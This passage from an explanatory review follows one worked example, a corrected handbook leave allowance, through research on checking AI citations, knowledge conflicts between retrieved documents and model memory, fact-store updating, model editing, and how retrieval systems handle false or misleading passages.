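The scores for each step reduced checking. Participants who saw them searched the web on 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2% for the group without uncertainty information. The paper also reports a fall in link clicks from 55.7% to 31.8%, but the second figure is doubtful because the paper gives rates for the same group of 11.8% when the AI was right and 20.4% when it was wrong, which can't average 31.8%. The shading instead raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%.

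None of the displays made a detectable difference to accuracy, which was 62–66% in every group, or to the time people took. People who checked less did about as well as those who checked more, so the extra checks may not have helped much. The questions were hard for people without medical training. One participant reported verifying carefully and feeling very confident, but got half the answers wrong.

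The uncertainty scores may also have been unreliable. The model itself produced the scores for whole answers and for reasoning steps, and Villavicencio and colleagues note that models are often overconfident even when wrong.

### Choosing the quotations first

Checking claims against their sources is slow and turns up few problems. If 11% of claims lack support, as Xu and colleagues found for AI Overviews, a reader who picks claims at random will have to check about nine, on average, to find one that is unsupported. Some designers have therefore tried to make each check quicker.

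GopherCite chose its quotation after writing the answer. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, reversed that order. Their method starts by having the model copy out the parts of the documents that bear on the question. A program looks for each quotation in the documents and discards any it can't find. The model then sorts the quotations into groups, one for each sentence it will write, and puts the groups in order. Finally it writes the answer a sentence at a time, choosing each sentence to maximize

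p(sᵢ₊₁ | s₁, …, sᵢ, Cᵢ₊₁),

where s₁ to sᵢ are the sentences written so far and Cᵢ₊₁ is the next group of quotations. That group becomes the new sentence's citation. A reader checking the claim about unused leave would see the few words about carrying over five days, instead of a link to the whole leave page.

For the test with people, the researchers compared a version that plans and writes the sentences together against the method of Gao, Yen and colleagues, in which the model cites whole documents as it writes. Both methods used Google's Gemini. Paid crowdworkers with a good record on similar tasks judged whether the citations supported each text.

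| Task | Checking time, whole documents (seconds) | Checking time, quotations (seconds) | Sentences fully supported, whole documents (%) | Sentences fully supported, quotations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of several documents | 47 | 22 | 89.3 | 79.9 |
| Answers to questions | 59 | 35 | 87.6 | 94.4 |

Checking time fell by 53% for summaries and 41% for answers when much shorter quotations replaced documents as citations. For answers, the average citation length fell from about 2,150 tokens to 48.

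In the summaries, however, more sentences lacked full support, because the model had added details from the text around its quotations. The crowdworkers marked 109 sentences as unsupported, though about 42% had partial support. The missing evidence was often in the same sentence as the quotation or the one next to it. A reader can go back to the document to find it, but searching uses up some of the time saved.

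A short quotation can also omit a condition, such as needing a manager's approval to carry over leave, so an incomplete answer can pass a quick check. Slobodkin and colleagues measured speed and support, but not whether shorter quotations helped the workers catch more errors.

### Linking each value to its field

When the source is a table or database, a citation can point to a single value. In *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) had a model write the name of a data field wherever a value should appear. For the handbook, it might write "Staff can carry over [leave.carry_over_days] unused days". A program then replaces the field name with its stored value, 5. A reader who hovers over the 5 sees which field it came from.

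A model that inserts a reference to a data field instead of writing the number itself can't miscopy the number, though it can choose the wrong field. In 20 basketball game summaries from each of two models, more than 99% of the references pointed to the right field. A simple program that matched numbers to fields after the text was finished got only 35–46% right, because the same number can appear in many fields of a game's statistics.

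To test whether the links helped people, the researchers asked 60 participants to judge whether summaries matched the table of statistics. Each participant saw four summaries, two with links and two without. The researchers had planted an error in some summaries by replacing one reference with another whose value differed by no more than two.

With the links, readers took 20% less time on average but were no better at finding errors. They also felt about 5% more confident in their decisions. The links should have helped with the planted errors, because each was a wrong reference that a reader could uncover with the mouse. A mistake in the surrounding words, such as naming the wrong team as the winner, may have no link.

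In the version of the method tested here, GPT-4 first wrote each summary as ordinary text and then converted it to use references. A system can therefore add precise links after writing and still save the reader time, as long as it adds them using something better than simple matching.

### Current systems and expert users

Agarwal and Sen studied a product in use in 2026, but they recorded clicks and did not measure whether users ended up believing something false. The experiments that measured judgement used models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and showed participants prepared material instead of a live system.

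In the experiments with Theta and with medical questions, the AI was wrong half the time. Current systems make fewer errors on short factual questions, which could make people less watchful and the remaining errors harder to catch. None of these experiments involved checking a research agent's report, which has dozens of citations and where a supporting passage may be deep inside a long page.

Most participants were members of the public recruited online. A lawyer reading a case summary or a human resources officer reading an answer about leave could do better, because they know which details matter and which sources go out of date. But they could also check less if the answer matches what they expect. None of these experiments measured how quickly or accurately experts check answers in their own field.

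They also don't show whether people check answers better when a system writes them from retrieved sources or when it writes them first, then checks and revises them. A direct test would give each kind of answer to a different group, using the same questions and a realistic rate of errors, and randomly assign who has to open the sources. Researchers could then count the errors each group caught and the minutes it spent.

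## Whether correcting the source corrects the answer

When a company corrects its leave page, it wants the next employee who asks to be told the correct figure, 25 days. In 2020, Lewis and colleagues ran an early test of whether updating a model's source updates its answers. They listed 82 world leadership positions whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and built a search index from a copy of Wikipedia for each date. They then asked the same model questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" with each index, without retraining it.

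| Search index | Correct for 2016 leaders (%) | Correct for 2018 leaders (%) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70 | 4 |
| December 2018 | 12 | 68 |

Replacing the index changed most of the answers to match the new one. The 12% is probably higher than the 4% because a newer article often names a leader's predecessor. Even with the right index, the model got about three in ten leaders wrong.

The test was also easier than most real corrections. Lewis and colleagues replaced the whole encyclopedia at once, so the new index contained no pages left over from 2016. A company usually edits one page and leaves the rest. The model that wrote the answers had only about 400 million parameters, so it remembered few facts that could conflict with the new text. Even so, on a standard set of questions, the system was right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer. Larger models remember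 much more, so it is less clear what they do when a document contradicts what they remember.

### Documents that contradict the model's memory

When a source contradicts what a model learned in training, researchers call it a knowledge conflict. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) created conflicts by swapping names in passages. One passage stated that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917. When they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" and asked who the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

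They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage. If p_o is the share of altered passages for which the model gives the original answer, and p_s is the share for which it gives the substitute, their memorization ratio is

M = p_o / (p_o + p_s).

Suppose a model gives the old answer 20 times in 100, the new one 50 times and something else 30 times. The ratio of old answers to old and new answers combined is 20/70, or 0.29. This ratio excludes the other 30 answers, which someone who has just corrected a source would also count as failures.

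Such answers were common. Models trained on questions from Google users gave the original answer up to 20% of the time and rarely gave the substitute more than half the time. Models trained on questions about news articles gave the original up to 75% of the time. When the researchers altered a passage to give "Chile" as the meaning of "El Pollo Loco" (Spanish for "the crazy chicken"), the model answered "the oiled bird".

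Larger models relied more on memory. On questions similar to the training data, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. But when Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training data, the ratio fell from 27.1% to 1.9% on new questions whose answers had appeared in training. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reported ratios below 3.6% and 8.5% on two question sets for a model trained to read many passages at once.

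Xie, Zhang and colleagues reached a very different result in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023), using fluent passages that argued for the wrong answer. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) reports that models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time in Longpre and colleagues' study and followed the document about 96% of the time in Xie and Zhang's. Longpre and colleagues' results vary too much with the training data to be summarized by one figure, but the two studies did find opposite tendencies.

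Jeripity Venkata's explanation is that swapping a name can leave a passage inconsistent. In one of Longpre and colleagues' examples, the altered text had "Hodgson" playing the Yankees in the 2017 American League championship series. The year and the opponent still pointed to the Houston Astros, and the model answered "the astros". People also found the altered passages harder to read. They marked the substitute as the answer 82% of the time, compared with 91% for the answer in an unaltered passage.

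Jeripity Venkata didn't test this explanation, but in *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), Fouilhé, Asher and Muller provide some support for it. They gave 31 open models a false statement such as "The capital of Poland is London", then asked for the capital. When they replaced the bare statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it, every model became more likely to give the false answer, by a median of 19 percentage points. But in one family of models, adding unrelated text about plant cells had a similar effect, so coherence may not be the whole explanation.

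This suggests checking the rest of the handbook page after changing the number. If the next line still describes the allowance as "four weeks", the page contradicts itself, and the model may go back to answering 20 days.

### Seeing the document before or after answering

Jeripity Venkata also tested whether it matters when the model sees the document. Each of the 450 questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film, came with one sentence giving a false answer. In the first version, the model saw the sentence before answering. In the second, the user's message quoted the model's earlier answer and then gave the sentence. In the third, the model's answer appeared as its own previous turn in the conversation, and the user then presented the sentence as a new source.

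The table shows how often each model adopted the document's answer. For models that had already answered, the last two columns split the results by how well known each subject was, measured by Wikipedia page views.

| Model | Document first (%) | Earlier answer quoted back (%) | Model answered first (%) | Answered first, obscure subjects (%) | Answered first, well-known subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
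| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 94.2 | 85.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 84.0 | 94.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 97.1 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 80.2 | 53.4 | 64.4 | 43.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 84.6 | 53.8 |

When the document came first, four of the five models followed it at least 96% of the time. After answering, most followed it less often, especially on well-known subjects. (DeepSeek's low figure is partly due to replies that gave neither answer, which made up about a quarter of its total.)

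Jeripity Venkata attributes the drop for Claude and GPT-5.5 to the structure of the conversation, but the wording changed as well. Only the last version included the words "new source disagrees", which may have prompted the model to weigh the two answers. The models also answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly without a document, so many of their initial answers were wrong. Every document was false, so the models were often right to reject them. Models may accept a true correction, such as a rise from 20 days to 25, more readily than an absurd claim about a famous film.

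These results apply only partly to revising a finished text. The 85.1% and 84.0% come from models that had just answered in the same conversation, whereas post-hoc correction often gives the text to a separate editor. The version that quoted the earlier answer back is closer to using a separate editor, and there Claude followed the document 94.2% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.2%. But the prompt still told the model that the answer was its own, and asked it to answer again instead of editing a text. The 85.1% and 84.0% are more relevant to an assistant that answers an employee from memory and checks the handbook only when the employee objects.

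Instructions had a larger effect than the order. On 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata told the models to answer only from the document, and all five did so essentially every time. A handbook system can easily include that instruction.

A company should still repeat its tests whenever it changes the prompt or the model. Fouilhé and colleagues found that rewording the question could change how often a model answered from memory by 80 percentage points or more. On average, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant raised reliance on memory by 21 points in one family of models and lowered it by 13 in another. These were open models with up to 32 billion parameters, and the prompts didn't include an instruction to rely on the document, so a commercial model given that instruction will probably vary less.

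### Old copies left in the corpus

In those experiments, the model was given only one version of the fact. The company's corpus may still contain the leaflet for new starters, which gives the old allowance of 20 days. According to Jeripity Venkata's review of earlier work, models given conflicting passages tend to follow the one that agrees with what they learned in training. Since 20 days is a common allowance, the model could follow the leaflet instead of the corrected source.

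The simplest remedy is to find the leaflet and withdraw it. This gets harder when the same fact appears in hundreds of documents. *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called ERASE that updates old entries whenever a new document arrives.

ERASE stores short factual statements, each with a record of when it was known to be true or false. Suppose the store contains "Mary and Bob work at UPS", and a new document reports that UPS has fired Mary. ERASE searches for the stored facts most similar to the document. A language model then labels each fact as supported, unaffected or made false by the document. The model tries to rewrite any false fact as a true one, in this case "Bob works at UPS". If it can't, the system keeps the old fact but marks it as false from that date. Finally, the model extracts any new facts from the document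 and adds them to the store.

Li and colleagues tested this on a stream of 1,149 news articles, using multiple-choice questions whose wrong options had been true at other times. By the end of the stream, ERASE was more accurate than standard RAG by 13 percentage points when both used Mixtral 8x7B, and by about 6 points when both used Llama 3 8B.

They also tested it on invented conversations between people whose jobs and hobbies kept changing. These results show how much of the gain came from the rewriting.

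| Model | What the system stored | Correct when the answer never changed (%) | Correct after two or more stated changes (%) | Correct after two or more changes, some only implied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | Passages (standard RAG) | 86.0 | 50.9 | 20.0 |
| | Facts, without rewriting | 82.7 | 52.7 | 30.2 |
| | Facts, with rewriting (ERASE) | 82.0 | 57.9 | 27.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | Passages (standard RAG) | 84.4 | 55.2 | 26.8 |
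| | Facts, without rewriting | 82.6 | 62.0 | 32.1 |
| | Facts, with rewriting (ERASE) | 82.0 | 65.2 | 31.7 |

For answers that had changed at least twice, ERASE beat standard RAG by 7 points with Mixtral and 10 with Llama. But some of that gain came from storing separate facts, and rewriting them added only about 5 points with Mixtral and 3 with Llama. When the answer had never changed, both systems that stored facts did slightly worse than standard RAG.

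Rewriting didn't help with implied changes. If Bob mentions a new job, Jane is no longer his coworker, even though nobody says so. The search often missed such facts, and the models struggled to work out the consequences. Similarly, if a handbook's full-time leave allowance changes, the 10 days that another page gives half-time staff must change too, but a search for text about the full-time allowance may not find that figure.

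For a short corpus, it may be simpler to put the whole handbook in the prompt and let the model compare the pages itself, although each question then takes more computation. When Mixtral could read the whole conversation, it answered 75.7% of the questions correctly after two or more stated changes, and 54.3% when some changes were only implied.

ERASE also makes some audits harder. People can inspect each edit as it happens, but a rewritten fact replaces the old entry and starts a new history. To explain an answer from last month, an auditor would need a saved copy of last month's store. Li and colleagues warn that models can introduce errors while editing, and that these could accumulate over many updates. Rewriting the store also leaves the leaflet unchanged, so new starters will still read that they get 20 days.

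### Changing the model instead of the source

A company could instead try model editing, which changes a model's behaviour on a particular fact, usually by adjusting some of its parameters. If this worked well, the answer would no longer depend on the search finding the right page.

He, Song and Sun (2025), in *Knowledge Updating?*, tested ten editing methods. In one test, they applied 839 invented facts one after another and then checked them all. One was that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria. An edited model should name Syria as his country even when the question is reworded, still name his mother correctly, and infer that his country's currency is the Syrian pound.

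The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. The last row shows the researchers' own alternative, which searches a list of the new facts and puts the relevant one in the prompt.

| Method | Edited fact correct (%) | Correct when reworded (%) | Other knowledge kept (%) | Implied facts correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 58.5 | 42.4 | 16.9 | 13.8 |
| WISE | 1.9 | 2.4 | 88.7 | 6.4 |
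| GRACE | 95.4 | 0.1 | 98.4 | 8.0 |
| New fact supplied as text | 92.4 | 83.6 | 98.0 | 35.3 |

ROME finds the parameters that seem to hold a fact and overwrites them. It wasn't designed for long series of edits, and in this test the changes accumulated until the model could barely answer anything. After only ten edits, the model kept less than 10% of the other knowledge tested. AlphaEdit is designed to protect existing knowledge while changing the weights, but the model still lost most of that knowledge.

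GRACE leaves the model's original weights unchanged and stores its edits separately. It recalled 95.4% of the edited facts but almost none of them when the questions were reworded. It also did no better on facts implied by the edits than the unedited model, which scored 7.9%. An employee who asked about "holiday allowance" instead of "annual leave" might still get the old figure.

Supplying the fact as text worked much better overall, but the model still answered only about a third of the questions about implied facts correctly. Correcting a source can therefore fix the direct answer but leave related answers wrong. These results come from He and colleagues, who were comparing their own method with its rivals on models with only seven or eight billion parameters. Larger models would probably reason better from the text.

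A model trained on new information can also fail to connect related facts. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) gives an example in which the UK's new head of state is "Sebastian I" and its new head of government is "Eleanor Sterling". A model trained on facts one at a time was asked who leads the government of the country where Sebastian I is head of state. It took Sebastian I for the leader of a Spanish political party and named someone else as the leader of Spain's government.

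Supplying text can also change a model's answers to unrelated questions. *Aligning Language Models with Real-time Knowledge Editing* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on recent Chinese government statistics and company accounts that the models had almost never seen. One method, IKE, adds retrieved facts and worked examples to the prompt without changing the weights. With Llama 3.1 8B, it got 99.8% of the updated statistics right, compared with 21.6% for ROME. But the model gave the same answers as before to only 11.2% of unrelated common-sense questions. With a smaller model, Qwen2.5 3B, the figure was 82.4%, so the damage depends heavily on the model.

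Tang and colleagues avoided this by adding a filter that checks whether any stored fact is relevant to the question. If none is, the original model answers without added text. With Llama, their system still got 99.8% of the updated statistics right and left every common-sense answer unchanged. It did less well when it had to combine two new facts, getting 56% right on questions about company accounts, such as working out a debt ratio from assets and liabilities.

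For a handbook, editing the source is clearly the better choice.

### Rough odds for the leave page

How likely is an employee to get the right answer after someone corrects the page? Suppose the company has rebuilt its search index. The system retrieves the new page with probability 0.90. If it does, the chance that no old copy interferes is 0.85. If nothing interferes, the model follows the page with probability 0.98. These figures are illustrative, though the last is close to the results for GPT-5.5 and Claude when they saw the document first. The chance that all three steps succeed is

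0.90 × 0.85 × 0.98 ≈ 0.75.

About a quarter of answers could still fail after the correction, even though each step seems fairly reliable.

| What goes wrong | Calculation | Share of all answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The search misses the new page | 1 − 0.90 | 10.0 |
| An old copy interferes | 0.90 × 0.15 | 13.5 |
| The model doesn't follow the page | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.02 | 1.5 |

With these odds, a model that always followed the page would raise the total only from 0.75 to 0.77. A perfect search would raise it to 0.83, and removing every old copy would raise it to 0.88, so the company should start with the leaflet.

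When GPT-5.5 had already answered a question about a well-known fact from memory, it then followed the document 71% of the time. Replacing 0.98 with 0.71 lowers the total to 0.54. One company's allowance isn't a well-known fact, so 0.98 is more realistic here, but the figure for a question about a recent change to national employment law could be closer to 0.71.

The calculation counts every interference as a failure. But the model might receive both figures and use the newer one because the page has a date. If the search misses the page, the model might decline to answer, which is better than giving the wrong allowance. It could also guess 25 without any retrieved page.

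A company can measure how often the old answer persists by asking the question in many ways after each correction. If one wording in ten still gets the old answer, a random sample of 20 wordings will include at least one that does about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). The test should include related questions, such as how much leave half-time staff get. If an answer still gives 20 days, the saved prompt is better evidence of the cause than the citation, since a model can cite a page it didn't use.

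### When the new document is wrong

A model that readily follows corrections will also follow mistakes. If someone in human resources types 52 days of leave instead of 25, the system may give every employee the wrong number. The same applies if someone deliberately adds a false page to the corpus.

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, told three small models to decline to answer if the passages didn't contain enough information. They answered no more than 3% of the questions when the answer was missing. When one passage had a plausible false answer, they answered 41.6%, and 63% of those answers repeated the false one while only 3% were right. A false passage, like the old leave page, can contain enough information for an answer.

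Larger models also make this mistake. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, gave models 2,250 questions with false or distracting retrieved text. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 63.0% correctly, and three Claude models answered 76–79%. Gemini had written the misleading text, which may have made the test harder for it than for Claude. In a deliberately extreme test where the retrieved text asserted a common misconception, standard RAG answered only 15.0% correctly.

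Telling Gemini to override the document when it conflicted with established facts raised its score on the 2,250 questions from 63.0% to 73.5%. A longer procedure, in which the model compared the document's answer with its own and examined where they disagreed, raised the score to 78.1%.

These defences also work against corrections. A true update and a false passage can be hard for a model to distinguish, because both contradict what it learned in training. Setiawan had the models decline to answer whenever the passage disagreed with a confident answer from memory. This cut the share of misleading questions they answered from 41.6% to 13.3%, but also discarded many correct answers. When Jeripity Venkata told models to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini followed the false document only 6–12% of the time. With the same instruction,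 a handbook system might ignore the new leave allowance.

ERASE can spread a false statement, because it may rewrite other entries to agree with the false one. Li and colleagues therefore suggest checking that new information comes from a reliable source before adding it. For the handbook, the company could limit who can change a page, have a second person approve changes to figures such as the leave allowance, and keep the previous version so that it can be restored.
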